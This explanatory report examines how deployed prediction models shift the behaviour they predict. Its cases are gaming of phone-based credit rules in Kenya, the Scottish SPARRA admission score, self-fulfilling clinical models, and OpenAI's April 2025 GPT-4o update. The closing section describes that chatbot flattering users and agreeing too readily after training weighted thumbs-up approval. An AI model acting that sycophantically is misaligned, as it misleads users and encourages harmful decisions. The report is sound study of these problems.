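| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.77 | alternates between 0.99 and 0.01 | 96 and 0.98 |

The two methods agree when behaviour is hard to change. When it is very easy to change, retraining alternates, as the traffic forecasts did. A high weight causes so much gaming that the next version gives the behaviour almost no weight. Once people stop gaming it, the weight rises again. Dropping the behaviour altogether would give an error of 1 in every row, so a small weight is worth keeping even in the last row.

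The estimator does not always reduce the weight. If the people the rule is meant to select also find gaming easier, their extra effort helps to identify them. In one such simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming reduced the squared error of an ordinary regression from 24.6 to 20.5, and the strategy-robust rule reduced it to 10.4.

### What happened when people could see the rule

In the last eight weeks, participants received offers of money, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high-income earners. The researchers randomly varied which of eight characteristics the app predicted, which of two rules it used, and whether participants could see the rule. People in the transparent group saw the formula and a calculator that showed what each change would earn. The others saw only the target and the maximum reward. Nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic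 later received the same challenge with the formula hidden.

The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and drops weak predictors. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were slightly harder to change.

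The researchers measured error as the root-mean-square gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristic. These are averages across all eight characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

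When participants could see the rule, the strategy-robust version had an 11% lower error than the standard one (*p* = 0.021). Compared with the standard rule kept hidden, error was 23% higher when the standard rule was shown and only 9.3% higher when the strategy-robust rule was shown. When the rules were hidden, the difference between the two versions was small and not statistically significant. The difference for income alone with the rule shown, $3.68 against $3.48, was also not statistically significant, and it came from only 164 person-weeks.

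A developer who compared the rules only on records from weeks without incentives would have chosen the standard one.

The size of the advantage may not carry over to other uses. The researchers chose the eight characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them, and they acknowledge that this favours cases that are sensitive to gaming. Some of the characteristics were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts sent in a participant's first week. Phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. The experiment may also have understated the advantage, because the rules used in the field contained some errors and relied on preliminary cost estimates. The median rule captured about 90% of the improvement expected from the final version.

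The behavioural model was much better at choosing a rule than at forecasting the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when participants were shown it, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the strategy-robust rule was closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, so it may not need precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change.

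People did not respond as neatly as the formula assumes. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when people could see it, compared with only 39% when they could not. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) uses an earlier version of the experiment to criticise the standard theory, in which everyone responds perfectly, and shows that the theory's stable solutions depend on this assumption. In the lending example, a few applicants might stay at 10, 11 or 12 and repay loans elsewhere. If the lender learned of this, it would have a reason to lower the requirement from 13, and the gaming would resume.

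### Anticipating the response or retraining after it

The field experiment compared the strategy-robust rule with a standard rule that the researchers did not retrain, so the evidence on retraining comes from simulations. In one simulation, with three behaviours and large differences in people's ability to game the rule, retraining on only the latest data produced squared errors that alternated between about 4,200 and 1,500, compared with 6.9 for the strategy-robust rule. When each retraining used all the data so far, the error fell to 10.1 on the third version and eventually to 7.2. Most of the long-run difference therefore came from discarding old data, which developers can avoid without measuring how hard each behaviour is to game.

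Another simulation used the costs from Kenya and retrained LASSO on the latest data in each round. It performed almost as well as the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually performed worse than the original model. Both simulations assume that people behave as the researchers' model describes, which favours a method built on that model.

Even where retraining eventually gives nearly the same result as anticipating people's responses, it makes mistakes along the way. A few rounds of bad predictions may be acceptable for a hospital's bed forecast, but a lender can lose a lot of money in that time. Anticipating the responses avoids some of this loss, but it takes months of experiments to estimate how hard it is for people to change their behaviour. This approach is most attractive when a rule is new, mistakes are expensive or the law requires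 the lender to explain its decisions.

The costs can also change. A phone company may start to offer free texts, or somebody may write an app that sends them automatically. The estimates from Kenya come from one-week challenges, and people who have months to practise may find easier methods. The lender would then have to measure the costs again, much as it would otherwise retrain the model.

Asking people to guess the costs is quicker but less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, how Kenyans would respond to various payments, and the guesses correlated at 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulation, rules based on the guesses did better than LASSO at predicting income, but no better at predicting intelligence. One respondent pointed out that someone paid for every second of a call could leave the line open all day. The cost would then hardly rise with each extra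 second, contrary to the formula.

### Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors

The participants in Nairobi wanted a payment, not to damage the app, but a news report cited by Björkegren and colleagues describes a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. He or she worked out how the lender's model made them, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Retraining the model afterwards would not recover the money.

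Spammers and malware authors resemble the fraudster more than the ordinary applicant. Researchers in adversarial machine learning often model such attackers as wanting exactly the opposite of what the defender wants. The effort these attackers need to change their behaviour is hard to estimate because they will not join an experiment that measures it. That effort also depends on shared knowledge. Each applicant in Nairobi had to make their own calls, but one spammer who finds a gap in a filter can send a million messages through it or sell the discovery to others. The Kenya study estimated an average response, which is of little use for predicting what an opponent who needs to succeed only once will do.

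Attackers can't change everything, which helps the defender. Björkegren and colleagues note that changing a message to get past a filter may defeat its purpose, since an advertisement has to mention its product. Malware similarly has to keep doing what it was written to do. Detectors that rely on features attackers need are harder to evade, but attackers can still look for a feature the detector uses that they can do without.

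Tests on old samples overstate a detector's security because the people who wrote those samples were not responding to the new detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of a collection of known malware, and an attacker can privately check new variants against it. If each variant independently has a 1% chance of passing, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. The attacker releases only a variant that passes. The detector initially misses it every time, while still scoring 99% on the old collection. Real variants are not independent, so the exact numbers will differ.

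Accuracy can fall sharply even without a hostile opponent. In simulations from *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier that ignored people's responses was 81% accurate on the original data, but only about 54% accurate once the simulated people changed their features to get a better result. Guessing would give 50%. A method that anticipated the changes nearly matched the original accuracy on several datasets, but it had the correct cost function, which a defender would not have for an unknown attacker.

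Defenders therefore still need to retrain quickly on new attacks, but they often discover those attacks late. A social media platform may take years to learn that foreign groups have gamed its ranking of posts. Even when defenders test a detector chronologically, as was done with the Montreal hospital visits, the test samples come from attackers who were trying to evade an earlier detector.

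## Scotland's hospital-admission score: when doctors act on the prediction

Doctors, like fraudsters, change their behaviour in response to a model, but they do it to prevent the worst outcomes it predicts. If a doctor sees that a patient will probably end up in hospital and arranges care that prevents it, the prediction was useful, but the records show a high-risk patient who stayed well. Anyone who later tests the model on those records will count the prediction as an error.

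Scotland has been building up such records for years. SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) is a score from 1% to 99% that estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Public Health Scotland, a national agency, calculates it monthly for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a project page by some of the score's developers. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care for those at high risk. Planners can combine the scores to estimate future demand.

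The first version dates from 2006. Version 3 followed in 2012 and consists of four statistical formulas for groups such as over-75s and children under 16. Public Health Scotland fitted the formulas only once, but each person's score changed with new entries in their medical record.

### What version 4 improved

Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 of the score from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, and describe it in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. For each person on each of three dates in 2016 and 2017, they used up to three years of earlier records, such as prescriptions and hospital visits, to predict whether the person would have an emergency admission or die in the following year. They counted deaths because a person who died at home would otherwise appear to have had a good outcome.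 About 9% of the 12.9 million person-date pairs were followed by an admission or a death within the year.

The researchers split the people at random into three groups, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, then rotated the groups. Version 4 had an average AUROC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3. This small gain matters at the top of the list. The 50,000 people whom version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to be admitted than version 3's top 50,000.

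The researchers also tested whether a model of this kind needs frequent retraining. They trained a separate model as of May 2014, with only one year of earlier records, and used it unchanged on five later dates up to May 2017. Its AUROC did not fall significantly. But scores calculated in 2014 and never updated became less accurate because patients' health changed. Recalculating the scores was therefore enough for those years, without retraining the model. The test ended before Covid-19, which the researchers name as a possible source of distribution shift.

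GPs will not receive exactly the model that the researchers tested. Privacy rules kept the trained model inside a secure computing environment, so they had to rebuild the data processing and retrain the model elsewhere, with different software versions and a different split of the data. They then checked that the new model's AUROC and calibration were similar to the original's.

### How an update can undo good care

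GPs could see version 3's scores throughout the years that supplied version 4's training data. Suppose 1,000 patients share a condition that carries a 40% risk of admission within a year. Version 3 gives them a score of 40%, and their GPs arrange extra care, which cuts admissions that year from 400 to 200. Version 4, trained on these records, gives the same patients a score of 20%, which is too low to prompt a GP to act. If version 4 replaces version 3, the extra care stops and admissions go back to 400.

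A holdout set doesn't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same years and the same doctors.

| For patients with this condition | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 40% | 20% |
| Admission rate in the holdout set | 20% | 20% |
| Average squared error on the holdout set | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Actual risk if GPs see only this version | 20% | 40% |

Version 4 performs better on the test, which correctly measures how well each version predicts admissions while GPs can see version 3. But the agency has to plan for a future in which GPs can no longer see version 3.

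Liley and colleagues express this as conditional probabilities. Version 3 estimates P(admission | *X*), the risk under ordinary care, where *X* is what the records show about a patient. The researchers ignore the influence of earlier versions because those covered less than 30% of the population. Version 4 estimates P(admission | *X*, version 3's score), the risk after doctors have responded to version 3. Version 4's estimates are therefore right only while doctors still receive version 3's scores.

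The same problem makes version 4's measured advantage harder to interpret. Where the two versions differed by more than ten percentage points, version 4 was better calibrated on the held-out data. That could be because version 3 was out of date, or because its high scores had prompted care that kept some of the 50,000 people on its list out of hospital.

Nobody knows how large the effect is in Scotland. Liley and colleagues say that they cannot observe how the health service would behave without version 3, because it is available to GPs throughout the country. The hazard is greatest where the score has helped patients most, so version 4 may have learned nearly the right risks if most GPs ignore the score or have little to offer the patients it flags.

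Repeating the update doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls the practice naive updating. In the example, a version 5 trained after the extra care had stopped would estimate a 40% risk and restore the flag, and version 6 would remove it again. Scotland used version 3 without an update from 2013 to 2023, so a full cycle could take decades at that pace.

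If GPs adjust the amount of care to the score, retraining can instead settle at a stable point and still leave patients worse off. Suppose that a score of *s* leads to care that lowers the risk from 0.4 to 0.4 × (1 − *s*). With version 3's score of 40%, the actual risk is 24%. Repeated retraining brings the score to 28.6%, where it is perfectly calibrated because the actual risk is also 28.6%. But patients now get less care than they did when the score was too high, so their risk is higher.

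### Showing the higher score

Ideally, a GP would act on the version 3 score, then check the version 4 score to see what risk remained. Liley and colleagues consider this impractical and propose showing GPs only the higher of the two scores. In the example, patients keep their score of 40% and their care continues.

The researchers report a mild loss of AUROC and calibration in return. Some loss is inevitable because the higher of two uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If each score were equally likely to be five points too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the higher score would be 2.5 points too high on average. The real scores are strongly correlated, so the bias should be smaller.

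Even a small bias matters to a planner who adds up thousands of scores to forecast demand, as the bed forecasts in Perth showed. When extra care works, GPs and planners also need different scores. A GP deciding whether to arrange the care needs to know a patient's risk without it, while a planner counting beds needs the risk after patients have received it.

The rule also makes it hard for a score to fall. If a new drug halved the risk for everyone with some condition, version 3 would still show the old figure, and GPs would keep spending time on patients who no longer needed it. The problem would return with a future version 5, because its training data would come from years when GPs were responding to the higher of versions 3 and 4. By the same reasoning, GPs would then need to see the highest score from all three versions.

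It is unclear whether GPs now see version 4, or in what form. The 2024 paper announced a national release but said only that GPs "could receive" the higher of the two scores. The Vallejos Group's undated page describes version 4 as soon to be deployed, "replacing SPARRAv3", and doesn't mention combining the two. If version 4 replaces version 3 without being combined with it, patients will face the hazard its developers described.

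### Leaving some patients without a score

A more direct solution is to calculate no score for a random group of patients and train the next version on their records. Their doctors cannot respond to a score they don't have, so the records show the risk under ordinary care. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) calls these patients a holdout set, but they differ from the test data described earlier because developers use them for training and because the patients go without a score. Developers have to set up this group deliberately, since scored patients whose doctors chose not to treat them are not a substitute. Those doctors may have had good reasons.

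The size of the group involves a trade-off. A small group gives an inaccurate model, which harms everyone who receives a score, while a large group leaves many people without one. Some invented figures show how the two costs balance. Suppose that Scotland scores 4 million people, that going without a score causes one extra admission per 100 people, and that errors in a model trained on *n* people cause 25/*n* extra admissions per person scored. The total is

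0.01*n* + (4,000,000 − *n*) × 25/*n*.

The number of extra admissions is lowest, at about 1,975, with a holdout group of *n* = 100,000. A group of 10,000 or 1 million would lead to about 10,075. Under these assumptions, the best group size grows with the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many people would need a group only twice as large.

About 1,000 of the 1,975 admissions would be among the people who go without scores for everyone else's benefit. The 2022 paper concedes that the practice "appears ethically tenuous". The Vallejos Group has studied whether patients would have to consent, and whether the trial would meet the usual condition of equipoise, meaning that doctors are unsure which group will do better. That condition becomes harder to meet as evidence grows that the score helps.

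### When harm makes a model look better

Doctors use SPARRA to direct more care to people with high scores, and when that care prevents admissions, the predictions look wrong. When doctors use a model to direct care away from people, its predictions can look right as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre.

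The centre gives palliative radiotherapy, which is not meant to cure, to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has grown. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is refusing the patients who would have benefited and treating those who gain nothing from it.

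The paper's main text gives no figures for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 40 patients in the fast-growing group and 70 in the slow-growing group survive for six months. After the change, only 20 in the fast-growing group survive that long, while the slow-growing group still has 70 survivors. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A team monitoring AUROC would therefore report an improvement even though 20 more patients had died within six months.

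The example is invented, but doctors do sometimes use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is partly meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They don't present evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem covers a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature of the patient, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model's release, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after release, and harmful if one group's outcomes get worse. It proves that some models are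 both self-fulfilling and harmful.

The proof relies on only one group's treatment changing. A rise in AUROC means the gap between the groups has widened. Whether this is good depends on which group's outcomes changed, which in turn depends on what doctors did before.

| What the model predicts and whom doctors now treat | Treatment before release | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
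| A good outcome; they treat those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; they treat those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; they treat those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; they treat those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row resembles SPARRA. If half the patients have a 40% risk and half a 10% risk, a model that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.70. If extra care then lowers the 40% risk to 20%, the AUROC falls to 0.60. Withdrawing the model because of that drop would return the higher-risk group to a 40% risk.

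The conditions for harm do not depend on the model's accuracy before release. A high AUROC on historical records, even from other hospitals, therefore does not show that treating patients according to the model will help them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also varied the size of the treatment effect in a numerical experiment. They found that models could be both harmful and self-fulfilling without extreme effects, even when the treatment helped patients on average. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

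They offer the table for checking a model already released without a proper trial, and advise against relying on it for new models. The table wouldn't settle the case of SPARRA, which uses many features and was introduced into a health service where some high-risk patients already received extra care.

Calibration gives a better warning in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. However, a change in the patients the centre receives or a treatment that had started to fail could produce the same gap. A model that stays well calibrated isn't reassuring either, because of a second theorem. If a model is calibrated on the historical data and still calibrated after release, its prediction for a group equals the group's outcome rate under both the old and new treatment policies. The two rates must then be the same,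 so either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with good calibration both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions. That is true for the outcome the model predicts, but patients may care about other outcomes too. Suppose the cancer centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, who gained nothing from it. Survival would have stayed at 40 and 70, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

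### When success makes a model look worse

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model and its patient data to simulate how far effective treatment can distort monitoring. When the model raised an alert for an untreated patient, the simulation added a treatment with some probability. If that patient had gone on to have the bad outcome, the added treatment prevented it with a second probability.

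The model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as both probabilities approached 1, even though the researchers never changed the model. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value as low as 0.24 means that patients who had a bad outcome usually had lower scores than patients who did not. Treatment had prevented the bad outcome in nearly everyone with a high score, so the bad outcomes that remained were mostly in patients with low scores. This is an extreme case, since few treatments work every time, but any effective treatment lowers the measured AUROC.

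Standard maintenance could make the problem worse. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends, among other measures, software that monitors a clinical model and triggers an update when its performance falls. This is sensible when performance falls because the patients have changed or staff record data differently. If it falls because treatment is succeeding, the software would trigger a naive update, and the new version would stop producing the flags that had been preventing harm.

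Ansari and colleagues try to recover the accuracy the model would have shown if nobody had acted on it. They first estimate how much the treatment changes a patient's risk, then work out how many bad outcomes the additional treatments prevented, and add those back. For the share of alerts that are correct, the formula is

corrected share = P(*D* | *A*) − *CE*/P(*A*),

where *D* is the bad outcome, *A* is an alert and *CE* is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. *CE* is negative if the model helped. It equals the average effect of treatment on those treated after release times the share of patients treated then, minus the same product for the period before release.

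Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert, and that 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors previously treated no one and now treat all 100, which halves the patients' risk. Only 20 deteriorate, so the alerts seem to be right 20% of the time. The treatment lowers each treated patient's risk by an average of 20 percentage points and reaches a tenth of all patients, so *CE* is −0.02. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%, which matches the share who would have deteriorated without treatment.

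The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which makes a treatment look less effective than it is. If the researchers estimate the effect at 10 points instead of 20, the formula gives 30%, and they might conclude that a sound model had declined. To avoid this, they have to measure everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no test can confirm that they have.

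In simulations with a million artificial patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was too low by about 65% at one level of treatment. However, the simulated doctors based treatment on nothing beyond the model's inputs, its alerts and, in one scenario, a new test result. Real doctors also notice when a patient looks unwell. The method assumes that a model makes one prediction per patient and affects doctors only through its alerts, so it would need changes before anyone could use it for SPARRA, which shows GPs a new percentage every month.

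Under these assumptions, the share of patients without an alert who stay well needs no correction. Doctors act only on alerts, so this share is the same as it would be without the model. A hospital can therefore keep using it to check directly whether the model has started to miss more cases.

### Measuring the effect on patients

Correcting the accuracy figures shows whether the predictions are still sound, but not whether patients are better off. That also depends on whether doctors trust the score and can offer useful help. Comparing outcomes before and after the score's release is a weak test of whether patients benefit, because other things change at the same time.

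Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors or practices to work with or without the model's predictions. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups of patients is the effect of giving doctors access. Such a trial would have revealed the harm at the hypothetical cancer centre, whatever happened to the AUROC. It can also detect a benefit that would appear as a decline in accuracy monitoring.

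Trials like this need a lot of patients. In version 4's data, 9% of the examples ended in an emergency admission or a death. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 50,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8.5% at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that randomised whole practices would need more people, because patients of the same practice tend to have similar outcomes. With 5,000 patients per practice and a correlation between them of only 0.001, it would need six times as many, about 300,000 people or 60 practices in each group. The trial would also have to run for at least a year, since the score predicts admissions over a year.

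A country that scores millions of people could manage this, for example by introducing a new version to randomly chosen practices first. The practices still waiting would keep using version 3, so the trial would compare the two versions but wouldn't measure how much better either is than having no score. If the trial showed no difference, it couldn't by itself show whether the predictions, the doctors or the care had fallen short.

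The trial's designers also have to decide what counts as a benefit. Liley and colleagues point out that long-term steroid tablets would keep some people with mild asthma out of hospital but cause them unacceptable harm in other ways. If the designers counted only emergency admissions, they would judge the tablets a success.

A trial's result applies to the version of the score that doctors used in it, so each update raises the question of whether to run another trial. According to the 2020 paper on naive updating, European countries then treated an updated score as a new tool that needed its own evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting developers update a model as long as they monitored its performance, an approach the paper calls "potentially seriously flawed". Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that later guidance from the FDA and the European Medicines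 Agency still relies mainly on monitoring how well a model predicts.

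## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its live tests

A company that runs a chatbot seldom learns how the chatbot's advice turned out, whereas a health service learns within a year whether a patient ended up in hospital. The company therefore relies partly on whether users liked the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests and a live test, but the company began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

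### How the update reached everyone

OpenAI published the most detailed source, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

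The April update included fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

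Offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test. In such tests it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had already narrowed many candidate versions to a handful. Four employees told them that users preferred answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

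Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to the Times, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and staff opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against its testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

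- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

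### Approval as both the goal and the test

User approval was part of the training reward and also a measure in the live test, so a model that won approval by flattery would score well on both.

Suppose that an amount *f* of flattery in a model's answers raises approval by 2*f* but lowers the score from all other reward signals by *f*², because flattery makes answers less honest. If the developer adds approval to the reward with weight *w*, training maximises 2*wf* − *f*², which is highest at *f* = *w*. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 then raises the gain in approval from 0.2 to 0.6, and the loss on the other signals from 0.01 to 0.09. The larger weight will always do better in a live test that counts only approval.

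Meta ran an experiment of this kind on its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They added this prediction to the training reward with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, then compared the three chatbots in a live test with at least a million prompts each. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

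The chatbots' tone became bubblier, and their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training gave too much weight to hearts, the model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Meta could see the decline because it scored helpfulness and safety separately, whereas OpenAI had no separate score for flattery.

Meta's offline and live results also agreed closely. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to win hearts, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95. This agreement is not evidence that hearts are worth pursuing, because both tests measured hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the prediction to decide which models to release, but only alongside other checks.

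OpenAI's trial users were real people giving fresh ratings, and as far as anyone has reported, they did like the new model more. The problem therefore differs from adaptive overfitting, in which repeated testing against the same benchmark can make its scores unreliable. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured the flattery.

### Do people prefer flattery?

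Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to return to it.

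Because the alternative was disapproval, these results could reflect a taste for flattery or a dislike of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the flattering version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

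But more flattery does not always increase approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was given no special instructions, and two were told to flatter, either mildly or strongly. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the default version 4.41, but neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default.

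The default model was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the default version ended up correct on 59.6% and the accurate version on 81.9%. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage for extra flattery. It also could not separate the effect of agreement from that of a warm tone. Still, HH may have won its live test partly for other reasons, such as better memory.

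Data from people who compare pairs of answers point to a weaker preference for agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of such comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Many pairs were equally agreeable, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. There were exceptions, including a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena votes when users made invalid moral claims.

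A weak preference can have a large effect in training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. A single user would hardly notice this preference, but training applies it across many answers. In the calculation above, any positive weight on approval produces some flattery.

### Harm that ratings miss

In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. The researchers measured these effects soon after a single interaction, so the results do not show how long the effects last or what people went on to do.

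In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The flattering group consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt increasingly understood. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as a source of advice equal to friends and family.

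But users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, and these users spent no less time with other people. Their opinions of the chatbot stayed high throughout, which suggests that a longer A/B test would not have helped OpenAI much if it had relied on the same ratings.

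Ratings from ordinary use can miss similar problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average in conversations where users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that seemed contrary to their values, often with signs of regret.

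Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal harm that a user has noticed, but not a mistaken belief that the user still holds. The evidence is observational and covers only people who chose to leave a rating. Nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

A more direct question might have exposed the flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the average ratings were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a high-sycophancy chatbot would exceed a random rating of a low-sycophancy one about 95% of the time. The wording probably matters, though, because *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A survey that asked about bias could therefore have favoured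 HH.

### What the rollback repaired

In one sense the usual practice worked. OpenAI recognised the fault within three days of starting the release, reduced it the same night with a new system prompt, and restored the old model about five days after the release began. This fully fixed the problem for users who were merely irritated by the flattery.

But the practice also failed, because the complaints came only after everyone had the model. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The full release may have revealed the problem because users could compare strange answers in public, while people in the trial mostly rated the answers they saw themselves.

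OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If a user had already sent a furious message or quit a job on ChatGPT's advice, or had accepted a false belief, the rollback did not reverse that. There is no public count of how often such things happened while the update was live.

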